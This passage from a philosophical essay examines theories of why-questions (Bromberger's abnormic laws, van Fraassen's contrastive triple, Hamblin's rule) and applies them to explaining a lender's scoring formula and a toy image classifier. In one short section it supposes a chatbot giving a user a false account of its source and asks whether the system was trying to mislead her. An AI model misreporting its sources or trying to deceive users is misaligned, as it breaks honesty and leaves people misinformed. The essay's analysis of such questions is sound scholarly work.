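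This is a problem for lists of questions that also fix in advance what an answer will look like. The design procedure of Liao, Pribić and colleagues starts by asking users what they want to know and what a good answer would be. A user in a b-predicament can say what she wants to know but not what a good answer would be, and any answer she describes will be one she can already imagine.

But none of this counts against collecting the questions. If people can understand questions whose answers they can't imagine, they can usefully add those questions to a list, and "Why was I refused?" belongs there even if nobody yet has the concepts to answer it. Bromberger's argument also doesn't show that explaining any actual model requires new concepts, since that depends on what researchers find inside the model.

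Users can also lack the concepts they need to ask a question. The job-seeker who stumbled over the word "trained" was not in a b-predicament about the training data, because she had not yet understood the question. Users can't add such questions to a list until somebody teaches them the vocabulary, so a list that experts helped write has an advantage.

### Rules and their exceptions

Bromberger's conditions for explaining rely on the idea of a right answer, which he tries to define in *Why-Questions*. Salmon places him among the philosophers who broadly accepted Hempel's account of explanation and wanted to perfect it. Bromberger's definition keeps Hempel's deduction but restricts the laws it may use.

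Bromberger considers only why-questions that consist of the word "why" followed by a yes-or-no question. "Why did this gas expand?" contains the question "Did this gas expand?" and presupposes that the answer is yes.

A general rule, in Bromberger's sense, is a law-like statement that everything of one kind has a certain property, or that nothing of that kind does. It can be false. "No gas expands" is a general rule. In symbols, where F is the kind and G is the property (which may be a negative one, such as not expanding):

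∀x (Fx → Gx)

An abnormic law is a true law that states such a rule together with all its exceptions. The simpler type, which Bromberger calls special, has the form "No F is E unless it is A₁, or A₂, …, or Aₙ":

∀x (Fx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ A₂x ∨ … ∨ Aₙx)))

The double arrow is important because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Questions* point out, Bromberger clearly intends the stronger reading of "unless", on which anything of kind F that meets one of the conditions is also E. In everyday English, "unless" might mean only that nothing is E without meeting one of the conditions. Bromberger adds some requirements to exclude trivial and redundant laws.

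A general abnormic law covers more than two outcomes, as in Bromberger's example of the French plural. French nouns add *s* in the plural unless they have one of several endings, and the law gives the rule for each of those endings. Most nouns ending in *al* change it to *aux*, so the correct answer to "Why is the plural of *cheval* *chevaux*?" is "Because *cheval* ends in *al*."

An abnormic law completes a general rule if the rule is false and striking out the "unless" part of the law gives you the rule. So the law of French plurals completes "All French nouns form their plural by adding *s*." With these definitions, a statement is the correct answer to a why-question if it meets four conditions:

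1. There is an abnormic law, and the fact that the question asks about is one of the outcomes the law covers, such as expanding or not expanding.
2. The answer, the law and any other premises together explain that fact in Hempel's sense.
3. If we remove the answer and replace the law with the general rule it completes, the remaining premises lead to a conclusion incompatible with the fact. Apart from the false rule and the false conclusion, this deduction would also be an explanation in Hempel's sense.
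4. If we remove any part of the description of the kind F from the general rule, no abnormic law completes the rule that is left.

The third condition captures a common reason for asking why. A rule led somebody to expect one thing, and something else happened. The correct answer identifies what made this case an exception.

### The gas that expanded

Bromberger illustrates the definition with a law about gases. No sample of gas expands unless one of these things happens:

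- T: its pressure falls while its temperature stays constant.
- P: its temperature rises while its pressure stays constant.
- A: its absolute temperature rises by a larger factor than its pressure does.
- D: its pressure falls by a larger factor than its absolute temperature does.

Suppose somebody heats a sample of gas at constant pressure and it expands. Why did it expand? The proposed answer is P.

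Expanding is one of the two outcomes that the law covers, so the first condition holds. The second holds because we can deduce the expansion from three premises: the sample is a gas, P is true of it, and the law is true. For the third condition, we remove P and replace the law with the rule "No gas expands". From this rule and the remaining premise, that the sample is a gas, it follows that the sample did not expand.

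For the fourth condition, we remove "gas" from the rule, which leaves "Nothing expands". The law about gases doesn't complete this rule. "Nothing expands unless it is a gas and meets one of the four conditions" is false, because railway tracks expand on hot days. A true completion would have to list every kind of thing that can expand, from steel to bread dough, and the circumstances in which each does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is plausible that no such law exists, but also says that someone could dispute this.

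So P passes, and the correct answer is that the temperature rose while the pressure stayed constant. The deduction also needs the premise "It is a gas", but this isn't part of the answer because the deduction that leads to the wrong conclusion uses it too. Hempel and Oppenheim count all the premises as parts of the explanation, but Bromberger separates what someone should say in reply from what she can leave unstated.

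The law also provides a way to look for the answer. Someone who knows only that the gas expanded can check the four possibilities one at a time. If none of them holds, the supposed law is false and she has to revise it.

Under the definition, the wire does not explain why the pole is 40 feet high, because that would require a law that no straight, vertical pole is 40 feet high unless it has a 50-foot wire running from its top to a point 30 feet from its base. Many 40-foot poles have no wires, so there is no such law, and Bromberger argues that adding more exceptions would not produce one.

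### Two switches

An electrical circuit shows more clearly what the fourth condition does. A single loop connects a battery, a lamp and two switches, so the lamp lights only if both switches are closed. Both are closed, and somebody asks why the lamp is lit. Is "Because switch 2 is closed" the correct answer?

A true law seems to support this answer: no lamp in a circuit of this type with switch 1 closed is lit unless switch 2 is closed. The first three conditions hold. But if we remove "with switch 1 closed" from the rule, we get "No lamp in a circuit of this type is lit", and the abnormic law "No such lamp is lit unless both switches are closed" completes that rule too. The answer therefore fails the fourth condition. The correct answer is that both switches are closed.

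If each switch has its own path to the lamp, so that either is enough to light it, the law becomes "No lamp in a circuit of this type is lit unless switch 1 is closed or switch 2 is closed." If both are closed, "Because switch 1 is closed" and "Because switch 2 is closed" are each correct.

In the single loop, the fourth condition stops someone from hiding half of the answer in the description of the case. But the result isn't always what people want. If switch 1 has been closed for years and somebody has just closed switch 2, most people would say the lamp is lit because somebody closed switch 2.

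### Does the lender have an abnormic law?

"No applicant is refused unless the score is below 0" has the right form. It completes the general rule "No applicant is refused", which is false. It is also true on the strong reading of "unless", as long as the lender refuses everyone with a score below 0 and nobody else.

It is harder to say whether the lender's rule is a law. It holds for only one lender, and only until the managers change it. But the rule for French plurals is also local and could have been different, and Bromberger counts it as an abnormic law. It is hard to see why he should reject a rule that a company applies to every loan applicant. If he did, his account would provide no correct answers to most questions about why a program produced its output.

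The lender's rule then meets the first three conditions, with "Because your score was below 0" as the answer. It fails the fourth because we can replace "applicant" with the broader term "person" and the resulting rule, "No person is refused", has a true completion. The completed rule is "No person is refused unless she applies and the formula gives her a score below 0." So the strictly correct answer is "Because you applied and your score was below 0." The lender can leave out the first half because the applicant knows that she applied.

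The other half is nearly as unhelpful. Someone who knows that the lender uses a cut-off could have guessed it, and it does not tell her which of her figures mattered. The lender can do better by replacing the score with the formula behind it. The answer is then "Because three times your debt is more than twice your income plus your credit history", or 12 > 8 in her case. This answer meets Bromberger's conditions whenever the first does. Both are correct, and although the second is clearly more useful to her, Bromberger's account gives no reason to prefer it.

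She might prefer an answer about her debt alone. Applicants with an income of 3 and a credit history of 2 are refused only if their debt is more than 8/3, or about 2.67, and hers was 4. But this answer has the same structure as the single loop with two switches. The description of the group contains her income and credit history, and if we remove them, the remaining rule has a completion that mentions all three figures. So "Because your debt was more than 2.67" is not a correct answer on Bromberger's account, though it may be the most practical thing to tell her. It answers her question well if she already takes her income and credit history for granted, but Bromberger's conditions don't depend on what the asker takes for granted.

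### Teller's objection

In *On Why-Questions* (1974), Paul Teller argued that Bromberger's conditions allow answers just as bad as the one about the wire. Bromberger could exclude that answer because most poles don't have a wire attached, so Teller used a hypothetical wire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the answer to why the pole is 40 feet high is that a 50-foot wire stretched taut from its top would touch the ground 30 feet from its base.

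This is true of every straight, vertical pole that is 40 feet high, and of no other. So there seems to be an abnormic law that no straight, vertical pole is 40 feet high unless it meets this condition. According to Teller, Bromberger has to accept the answer, although a hypothetical wire explains the pole's height no better than a real one. Teller also found a general method for turning examples that Hempel's account wrongly accepts into examples that Bromberger's account wrongly accepts. The method relies on the fact that certain logically equivalent rewritings of an abnormic law are also abnormic laws.

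The fourth condition is different in the 1992 reprint. The original version depends on what happens when we remove part of the description, so its result can change with the wording. Suppose we call a circuit "primed" if it is a single loop with two switches and switch 1 is closed. "No lamp in a primed circuit is lit unless switch 2 is closed" means the same as the law that failed earlier. But now we can't remove the part about switch 1 without removing the whole word "primed", and "No lamp in a circuit is lit" would need a completion that covers every circuit. The original condition would therefore accept "Because switch 2 is closed" after all.

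Under the new version, we check whether the rule still has a completion when we replace its description with any logically weaker one, meaning one that the original entails but that doesn't entail the original. Being a primed circuit entails being a single loop with two switches, and the rule about those loops has a completion, so the answer fails again, as it should.

The amendment therefore solves a real problem, but not the problem of the hypothetical wire. Bromberger could point out that Teller's law also holds for towers, so the fourth condition forbids restricting it to poles. Teller could then choose the broadest version, for instance that nothing is 40 feet high unless a plumb line that just reached from its top to the level of its base would be 40 feet long. No weaker description is left to try, and the plumb line is no better an explanation than the wire.

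The new condition can also exclude too much. Being a gas entails being a gas or a prime number. Prime numbers don't expand, and they have no temperature or pressure, so the four exceptions for gases also complete the rule "Nothing that is a gas or a prime number expands." So the condition, taken literally, rules out P as a correct answer to why the gas expanded.

Bromberger could reply that nobody would call the statement about gases and prime numbers a law, and that the one about the plumb line only says what height is in a roundabout way. Both replies seem reasonable, but they rely on an understanding of whether a statement counts as a law, which isn't clear from its form. Teller drew a similar conclusion. According to AcaWiki's *On Why Questions*, a short summary of his paper, he held that neither Hempel's account nor Bromberger's is purely formal, because both depend on the notion of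 a law-like statement. He had no full solution, but he suggested describing the contexts in which people look for explanations.

We can make the same objection without hypothetical wires by using the auditor who worked out the applicant's debt from her score. The formula implies that no applicant has a debt of 4 unless her score is 12 less than twice her income plus her credit history, and our applicant's score is exactly that. If we ask why she has a debt of 4, this law completes the false rule "No applicant has a debt of 4", and the first three conditions hold. If we replace "applicant" with "person", there is presumably no completion, because people who never applied can owe 4 for countless reasons.

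So Bromberger's account counts her score as a correct answer to why she is in debt. He could avoid this problem in the wire example because few poles have wires attached, but every applicant has a score, so the same exception isn't available here. He could deny that the lender's formula is a law, but then he would also lose his answer to why the lender refused her.

### Acts and intentions

Bromberger's definition was not meant to cover why-questions about people's acts, intentions and mental states. This limits how far it applies to AI, because people ask such questions about models too. For example, a user may find that a chatbot gave her a false account of where it found a figure, and ask why it deceived her. In the ordinary sense, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. If she is asking why the chatbot tried to do that, her question is outside the definition's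 scope.

She could instead ask why the chatbot's reply contained a false statement about its source, which is a question of the form Bromberger considered. A correct answer would require an abnormic law about the conditions in which the model produces such statements. Since the law has to exist but nobody has to know it, a developer could give the correct answer without being able to show that it is correct. That would be little use to someone who has just found a false statement in the chatbot's reply.

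Even if the developer could state the law, it might not answer her original question, "Why did it deceive me?" Perhaps the model produces false sources whenever a question calls for a citation and its training data contained none. That would be a good reason to doubt that it was trying to mislead her, and the answer might then be that it didn't deceive her. But a law about when false statements appear could also hold for a system that does try to mislead people, just as a person may lie only in predictable circumstances. To find out which kind of system she has, she needs to know what the false statement was for, if anything.

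## When two why-questions are different questions

Bromberger's definition of a correct answer is useful only once we know which question someone is asking. It gives us no way to decide whether two people are asking the same question, which has already proved difficult. Liao and colleagues merged questions that seemed to them to have the same intent, and the applicant's "Why was I refused?" was split into four questions by intuition alone. To do better, we need an identity condition, which is a rule of the form "Q and Q′ are the same question if and only if …".

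### Same answers, same question

The best-known rule goes back to Charles Hamblin. In 1958 he put forward three postulates, which Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, takes as his starting point:

1. An answer to a question is a statement.
2. Knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question.
3. The possible answers are mutually exclusive, and between them they cover every possibility.

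If this is right, two people are asking the same question exactly when the same statements count as possible answers to both. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats the idea as a useful simplification and is "somewhat tentative" about it. He also warns against confusing the set of answers with the claim that one of them is true. "Either the cat is on the mat or it isn't" and "Either the theory of relativity is true or it isn't" are equivalent in classical logic because both are trivially true, yet the question about the cat is clearly different from the question about relativity.

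Groenendijk and Stokhof gave the rule a more exact form in the 1980s. On their view, a question partitions (divides up) all the ways things might be, with one part for each complete answer. Suppose only Paul and Nina might come to dinner. "Who is coming?" divides the possibilities into four: both, only Paul, only Nina, or neither. "Who is staying away?" produces the same four, so it is the same question. That seems right, since a complete answer to either question also answers the other.

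The rule sometimes treats slightly different questions as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?", which have the same complete answers, although "Yes" is a proper reply only to the first. The difference matters to linguists, but it hardly matters when deciding what a system should be able to explain.

The linguist Jonathan Ginzburg raised a more serious objection. Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki when a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki", and the attendant is satisfied. Later, as she gets out of a taxi in the city, the driver asks her the same thing, and the same answer now shows that she doesn't really know. Ginzburg thinks the attendant and the driver are asking the same question, which different information resolves in different settings, so a question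 can't be identified by its acceptable answers. Shaheen replies that if the two of them discussed it, they would agree that the attendant had wanted to know the city and the driver the part of the city. The dispute is partly about the word "question", but anyone answering the attendant and the driver needs to distinguish their requests, and Shaheen's way of counting questions does that.

Shaheen holds that why-questions have complete answers. A child can follow every "because" with another "why?", but he treats each follow-up as a new question. He also points out that people object to partial answers. If someone says that John McCain lost an election because of his running mate, someone else may protest that the economy and the war in Iraq were also part of the reason. The protest makes sense only if the question called for the whole reason. But what counts as the whole reason depends on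 the conversation, so we can't compare the answers to two why-questions until we have another way to determine what those answers are. Shaheen turns to van Fraassen for this.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

According to van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact that the question asks about. X is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and the alternatives (the foils) that the asker compares it with. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function. The wording of the question often gives only the topic, so the rest has to come from context.

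In one of his examples, a conductor in a power station has warped and someone asks why. She may be comparing it with another conductor that stayed straight, or comparing its present shape with its old one. She may want to know the events that led up to the warping or, if she already knows those, the standing conditions that allowed them to have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. She may even think, perhaps wrongly, that the warping has some function in running the station.

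Shaheen suggests thinking of the contrast class as the possible answers to an earlier question that the topic answers. If somebody asks why a shadow is 10 feet long, the earlier question may have been "How long is the shadow?", and the foils are that it is some other length, such as 8 or 11 feet. But the earlier question may have been "What is 10 feet long?", in which case the foils are that something else is 10 feet long, such as a line or a tape measure.

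Van Fraassen next defines a direct answer. A statement B is a direct answer to ⟨P, X, R⟩ if there is some statement A that R counts as relevant to P and X, and B is true in exactly the cases where this is:

P, and no other member of X, and A

If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer "Because your debt was 4" is short for "The lender refused you, it did not approve you, and your debt was 4."

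In an answer of the form "because A", the word "because" adds nothing to what has to be true. It only signals that A is the kind of reason the asker wanted. If someone wants to know what led van Fraassen to get up at seven, he can say "because I was woken up by the clatter the milkman made". If she wants his motive, he will say that he had no real reason, and he may still mention the milkman, but without a "because". This account depends heavily on the relevance relation, and critics have complained that hardly anything limits it.

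From the definition it follows that a why-question has three presuppositions:

1. The topic is true.
2. Nothing else in the contrast class is true.
3. At least one relevant statement is true.

Van Fraassen separates these presuppositions from the conditions under which a question arises, meaning that people in a given conversation can sensibly ask it. A question arises if what those people already accept implies the first two presuppositions and doesn't rule out the third. People can therefore sensibly ask a question that turns out to have no answer.

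### Adam and the apple

Van Fraassen's best-known example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?". Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, spells out what the asker might mean:

- Why did he eat it, rather than throw it away?
- Why did he eat it, rather than do something else with it?
- Why did he eat the apple, rather than one of the other fruits?
- Why did Adam eat it, rather than Satan?

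"Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the first two questions but not to the third, since a hungry Adam could just as easily have eaten a pear. An answer to the third might be that Eve offered him an apple. The fourth is less clear, but "Because *he* was hungry" can answer it if it means that Adam was hungry and Satan wasn't.

Gijsbers concludes from cases like the fourth that answers contain contrasts too, so the full form of an explanation is "P rather than Q, because C rather than D". This helps with the irrelevant premises that caused trouble for Hempel and Oppenheim. If a lender cites the day of an application, a Tuesday, as a reason for refusing it, the applicant will take this to mean "on a Tuesday rather than some other day", and that contrast made no difference to the decision. Gijsbers finds that an irrelevant detail does no harm when it suggests no such contrast. The lender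 could write "We refused your application after looking at your file on Tuesday morning, because of your debt" without misleading anyone about the reason.

Some why-questions seem to involve no alternative. Gijsbers treats "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" when the asker has nothing more specific in mind, so that one theory can cover every why-question.

Two people with different foils in mind can talk past each other without noticing. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who developed a contrastive theory at about the same time as van Fraassen, illustrated this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. His answer is true and would help someone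 deciding what to rob, but it doesn't answer the priest's question.

### Paresis and the applicant's relatives

Contrast can determine whether a why-question has an answer at all, as well as which part of a longer explanation somebody wants to hear, as in the apple example. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. Suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in discussing van Fraassen, that chance alone determines which of them get it. Ten people have untreated syphilis, and only John develops paresis. If we ask why John developed it in contrast to the other nine, there is no answer, because nothing about him made him more likely to get it. But if we ask why John developed it in contrast to Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, the answer is that he had syphilis and they didn't. The topic and the kind of reason wanted are the same in both questions,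 but only one has an answer, so they must be different questions.

Gijsbers argues that "rather than" works differently here than in the apple example. Adam can't both eat the apple and throw it away, but two people can both have paresis. He calls a question that compares two separate cases like this a contrast of parallels. It combines two ordinary questions, in this case why John got the disease (rather than not getting it) and why Bill didn't (rather than getting it). To answer it, we have to apply the same generalisation to each man.

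The refused applicant might ask a question of this kind. Her income is 3, her credit history 2 and her debt 4, which gives her a score of −4. Her brother has the same income and credit history but a debt of only 2, so he scores 6 + 2 − 6 = 2 and gets a loan. Her sister has the same credit history and debt but an income of 6, so she scores 12 + 2 − 12 = 2 and also gets one. The lender refused the applicant rather than her brother because of her debt, and rather than her sister because of her income. The refusal and the formula are the same in both comparisons, but a letter that names "the main reason" will fit only one of them.

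If the lender had money for only one more loan and gave it to whoever scored higher, "Why him rather than me?" would be an ordinary contrastive question. The lender could answer it with a single comparison of their scores, just as the judges of an essay competition can explain why Jones rather than Smith won first prize by saying that Jones wrote the better essay.

The philosopher Peter Lipton turned the pattern in these examples into a requirement, which he calls the Difference Condition. He holds that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. John's syphilis meets this condition in the comparison with Bill, who had no such infection, but not in the comparison with the other nine patients, who were all infected too. The applicant's debt of 4 meets it in the comparison with her brother but not with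 her sister.

Lipton adds that a contrast is sensible only if the two histories are similar enough for the difference to stand out. Elliott Sober similarly requires that fact and foil trace back to a common cause that made the fact more likely than the foil. His example of a question that fails is "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" Van Fraassen has no such restriction. As long as Kodály wasn't a vegetarian, the question satisfies the first two presuppositions, and van Fraassen can reject it only by saying that no true statement is relevant to it.

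### Doing without contrast

Hempel and Bromberger both took "Why P?" to be about P alone, and David-Hillel Ruben and Dennis Temple wanted to preserve this view. In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Temple argues that the contrast theory and the older approach, properly understood, give equivalent readings of why-questions. The idea is to move the contrast into the topic, so that "Why P rather than Q?" becomes "Why P and not Q?". If this works, a theory of why-questions doesn't need to treat the contrast as a separate part of the question.

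Lipton's main objection is that the contrastive question is sometimes easier to answer. He went to see the play *Jumpers*, and he prefers contemporary plays. His preference explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. John Carroll, another defender of the reduction, replied that it does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers this well with the case of someone who hates contemporary plays but loathes older ones even more. He too prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to give that preference as the reason he was at the theatre.

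Gijsbers also argues that the contrastive question is easier because anyone answering "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" may assume that he went to one of the two. Someone answering a plain "Why *Jumpers*?" may not assume this. Temple and Carroll could add the assumption to their reduced question, but that would bring back the contrast they were trying to remove.

Mark Risjord's rebuttal goes further, because it shows that the reduction confuses questions with different answers. Suppose that P rules out Q and also rules out S. Then adding "and not Q" or "and not S" to P adds nothing:

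(P and not Q) ⇔ P ⇔ (P and not S)

If "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P rather than S?" both reduce to "Why P?", they have to be the same question. Risjord's counterexample is Art, a vegan who is allergic to chocolate and has fruit for dessert. Art ate the fruit rather than skip it and have ice cream because he is a vegan, but he ate the fruit rather than skip it and have chocolate because of his allergy. Each foil includes skipping the fruit so that it is incompatible with what he did.

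### Cat, dog and fox

Classifiers are exposed to Risjord's argument because many of them output exactly one label, so each label rules out all the others. Consider a toy image classifier that measures two features of a picture, *a* and *b*, and gives each label a score:

cat = a + b
dog = b
fox = a

It outputs the label with the highest score. For one picture, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. The scores are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 2 for fox, so the output is "cat".

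One user thought the animal was a dog, and asks why the classifier chose cat rather than dog. The difference between those two scores is (a + b) − b = a, so the whole of cat's lead over dog comes from feature *a*. Another user thought it was a fox. Cat's lead over fox is (a + b) − a = b, and all of that comes from feature *b*. Changing one feature at a time confirms this:

| Features | Cat | Dog | Fox | Output |
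|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | cat |
| a = −1, b = 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dog |
| a = 2, b = −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | fox |

No change to *a* alone could ever make fox beat cat, and no change to *b* alone could make dog beat cat.

The two users have asked different questions, and each has a one-word answer that would be wrong for the other. Under the reduction, the first user is asking why the classifier output "cat" and not "dog", and the second why it output "cat" and not "fox". Since the classifier outputs only one label, both questions amount to "Why did it output 'cat'?", and the difference between them is lost.

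Ruben and Temple could say that both users should get the complete answer. The classifier outputs "cat" whenever *a* and *b* are both above 0, so the complete answer cites both features, and each user can find what she wants in it. This is reasonable with three labels, but a classifier with a thousand labels has 999 foils, and something different may account for the winner's lead over each of them. Even in the toy case, the complete answer doesn't show the second user that she should look at *b*. She might wrongly guess *a*, since it contributes 2 of cat's 3 points (measured against a baseline of zero).

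A better defence is to deny that "cat and not dog" and "cat and not fox" are the same topic. They are true in the same circumstances, but they are about different animals, and perhaps what a why-question asks depends on how someone describes a fact as well as on the fact itself. Van Fraassen mentions giving statements more internal structure, and says that the logic of explanation provides reasons to do so. This would answer Risjord's objection to the reduction. But the words "and not dog" would then matter to the question even though they make no difference to what is true, so they would function as a contrast class.

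Egler argues in *Why Understanding-why is Contrastive* that whether we judge someone to understand why something is so also depends on the alternatives under consideration. A user who has learned about *a* understands why the classifier chose cat rather than dog, but may still not know why it chose cat rather than fox. An experimenter who asks her whether she understands the output, but doesn't name a foil, won't know which contrast her answer is about.

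### Different questions with the same direct answers

The same example causes a problem for Hamblin's rule. Suppose both users would accept any statement about the value of a feature as the right kind of reason, so that they share a relevance relation R. Their questions are then:

Q₁ = ⟨cat, {cat, dog}, R⟩
Q₂ = ⟨cat, {cat, fox}, R⟩

By van Fraassen's definition, a direct answer to Q₁ has the form "cat, and not dog, and A", and a direct answer to Q₂ has the form "cat, and not fox, and A", where A gives the value of a feature. "Not dog" and "not fox" both follow from "cat", so we can drop them, which leaves "cat, and A" in each case. The two questions therefore have the same direct answers, such as "cat, and a = 2" and "cat, and b = 1". They are one question under Hamblin's rule but two under van Fraassen's triple.

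Van Fraassen can still explain how they differ, because he separates being an answer from being a good one. One of his tests for a good answer is how far it favours the topic over the foils. Given the scoring rule, "a = 2" guarantees that cat scores higher than dog, while "b = 1" doesn't settle which of the two scores higher. So "Because b = 1" is a direct answer to both questions but a good answer only to the second.

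We could save Hamblin's rule by narrowing R so that a statement counts as relevant only if it favours the topic over the foils. The two sets of answers would then differ. But we would need to know the foils to work out the sets, so anyone writing a specification has to state the contrast class whichever rule they prefer.

The triple has the opposite fault of sometimes separating questions that nobody wants to separate. The relevance relation R covers every topic and contrast class. Two people might agree completely about what is relevant to the classifier's choice of cat over dog, but disagree about what is relevant to the price of bread. Their relevance relations would then differ, so strictly speaking their questions about the classifier would differ too. This is easy to fix by counting two why-questions as the same if they have the same topic and contrast class, and the same statements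 are relevant to that topic given that class.

The repaired rule also helps with the question bank, which has separate categories for Why and Why not. If a lender can only refuse or approve, "Why did you refuse me?" and "Why did you not approve me?" have the same topic and the same single foil, so they can differ only in what the asker counts as relevant. Liao and colleagues pair the two categories with different kinds of answer. If the lender can also offer a smaller loan, the topics differ, because an applicant who gets the smaller loan can ask why the lender didn't approve the full amount, but not why it refused her.

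### Stress

Van Fraassen lets context determine the contrast class, but Bromberger thought this gave context too large a role. Someone who asks "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" wants to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, while stressing "apple" instead makes the question why he ate the apple rather than some other food. Van Fraassen would say that one interrogative expresses both questions. For Bromberger, changing the stress produces a different sentence with the same spelling. On this view, ordinary grammar accounts for much of the variation, and less of it depends on context.

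This is a reasonable point about spoken questions, but it doesn't remove the need for context. The user who expected a dog and the user who expected a fox would both say "Why did it choose *cat*?", with the stress on the same word. Bromberger could hold that this sentence always compares cat with every other label, and that a user with only the fox in mind should say "rather than fox". The sentence would then be unambiguous, but it would follow that most people don't ask the question they want answered.

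His point raises a problem for anything written. Typed queries and entries in a question bank don't show which word is stressed, so on his view the same written words could stand for several sentences. A designer who writes "Why this result?" on a card has lost the information that the user's spoken stress gave.

### How-questions

Charles Cross argued in 1991 that van Fraassen's theory is incomplete without how-questions. Not all how-questions are requests for an explanation, since someone who asks "How far is it to Cleveland?" wants to know a distance. According to Cross, a how-question is a request for an explanation when we can replace "how" with "in what way".

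He found contrast in these questions too, but of two kinds. "How do DNA molecules replicate, in contrast to molecules of benzene and hexane?" asks what is special about DNA, since the other two don't replicate. "How do reptiles reproduce, in contrast to mammals and birds?" is different, because mammals and birds do reproduce, and the asker wants to know what distinguishes the reptiles' way of doing it. In the first question all the foils are false, and in the second they are all true. Cross therefore adds a fourth part to the triple:

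Q = ⟨P, X, R, n⟩

A question presupposes that only the topic is true when n is 0, and that everything in the contrast class is true when n is 1. For example, n is 0 if someone asks how a new model multiplies long numbers when its predecessor couldn't. If someone asks how a model translates French as opposed to German, and it translates both, then n is 1. An engineer who answers the second question by describing what allows the model to translate at all has missed the point.

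Cross thinks why-questions can also have true foils. His example is a therapy group for alcoholics in which each member has to say why they, in contrast to the others, started drinking too much. The loan applicant could ask the same kind of question about herself and a neighbour who was also refused. His income is 1, his credit history 2 and his debt 2, so he scored 2 + 2 − 6 = −2. "Why did you refuse me, in contrast to him?" doesn't arise on van Fraassen's theory, because the foil is true. Yet it has a sensible answer, which is that her debt was too high and his income was too low. She would have got a loan with his debt, and he would have got one with her income.

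Others prefer to keep the rule that foils must be false. Risjord treats the question to the therapy group as an ordinary why-question that refers to other why-questions, such as why the person in the next chair drinks. Shaheen suggests that if we know little about the person, the only foil may be that she doesn't drink too much, and that a richer context could provide others. The lender has to compare the applicant's case with her neighbour's on any of these accounts, so the choice between them makes little practical difference.

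The fourth part lets Cross treat why and how as two forms of one kind of question. They differ in that the relevance relation picks out reasons in a why-question and ways in a how-question. Ways come in many kinds, just as reasons do. The answer to "How did you get here?" is a route, the answer to "How do you perform an appendectomy?" is a method, and the answer to "How will you justify this?" is an argument. A user who asks a chatbot how it got its answer may want the process that produced the text or an argument that the answer is right, and these could have very little in common.

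## What kind of reason is being asked for

Two people can agree on the topic and the contrast of a why-question and still want different kinds of reason. If our applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the lender could give a cause, "Because your debt was 4", or a purpose, "Because we want fewer bad loans". In van Fraassen's theory, the relevance relation marks this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the kinds of reason it can pick out as causes, justifications, purposes, motives, functions "and so on", and much of the criticism of the theory concerns how open-ended this list is.

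### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen makes his case with a short story, which Cani (2016) retells in *The Pragmatics of explanation*. A guest at a castle notices that a tower's shadow covers the terrace at sunset, and asks why the shadow is so long. The owner, a chevalier, says that he chose the tower's site and height to honour his ancestors. The height and the position of the sun determine the shadow's length. A servant instead tells the guest that the tower stands where the chevalier killed a maid he had loved. The chevalier had sworn that every evening at sunset the tower's shadow would reach the terrace where he first told her he loved her, so the tower had to be that tall.

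Suppose the terrace is 60 metres away and the sun is low enough to make shadows twice as long as the things that cast them. In the chevalier's version, a 30-metre tower gives a 60-metre shadow, while in the servant's, the chevalier built the tower 30 metres high because he needed a 60-metre shadow. Van Fraassen concludes that a shadow can sometimes explain the height of what casts it, if the asker wants the right kind of reason, although the flagpole example had seemed to show that it can't.

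He leaves the kind of reason to context partly because people's interests vary. After a fatal car crash, a doctor may give a haemorrhage as the cause of death, a police officer the driver's negligence and a mechanic a fault in the car. His other motive is his empiricism. He thinks science aims only to describe observable phenomena correctly, so he doesn't want to count a theory as better because it reveals hidden causes. In his view, people use scientific theories to explain things for their own purposes.

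Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that the story doesn't show what van Fraassen wanted, because the chevalier's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself doesn't. If his builder had miscalculated and the shadow stopped five metres short, the wish would still explain the height, but the actual shadow wouldn't. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that the story leaves the original flagpole problem unsolved, though he thinks it puts a better problem in its place.

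### Making any truth explain any fact

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection, from 1987, is that the theory lets anything explain anything. The argument needs only the definitions:

1. Take any two true statements. Let B be "The lender refused the applicant" and let A be "Paris is the capital of France".
2. Let the contrast class X contain B and its denial. B is then the only true member.
3. Let R be the relation that links A to the pair ⟨B, X⟩ and links nothing else: R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. In mathematics any set of pairs is a relation, so this one is allowed.
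4. The question ⟨B, X, R⟩ arises among people who know that the lender refused her and have no reason to deny that Paris is the capital. All of its presuppositions are true.
5. Its only direct answer is "The lender refused the applicant because Paris is the capital of France". For van Fraassen the word "because" adds nothing to what has to be true, so the answer is true.

A defender could say that this is a bad answer by van Fraassen's own tests, since the location of the French government doesn't favour refusal over approval. Kitcher and Salmon's other example is harder to dismiss this way. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer is a true description of the stars and planets, which might even imply the right date when combined with a suitable astrological theory.

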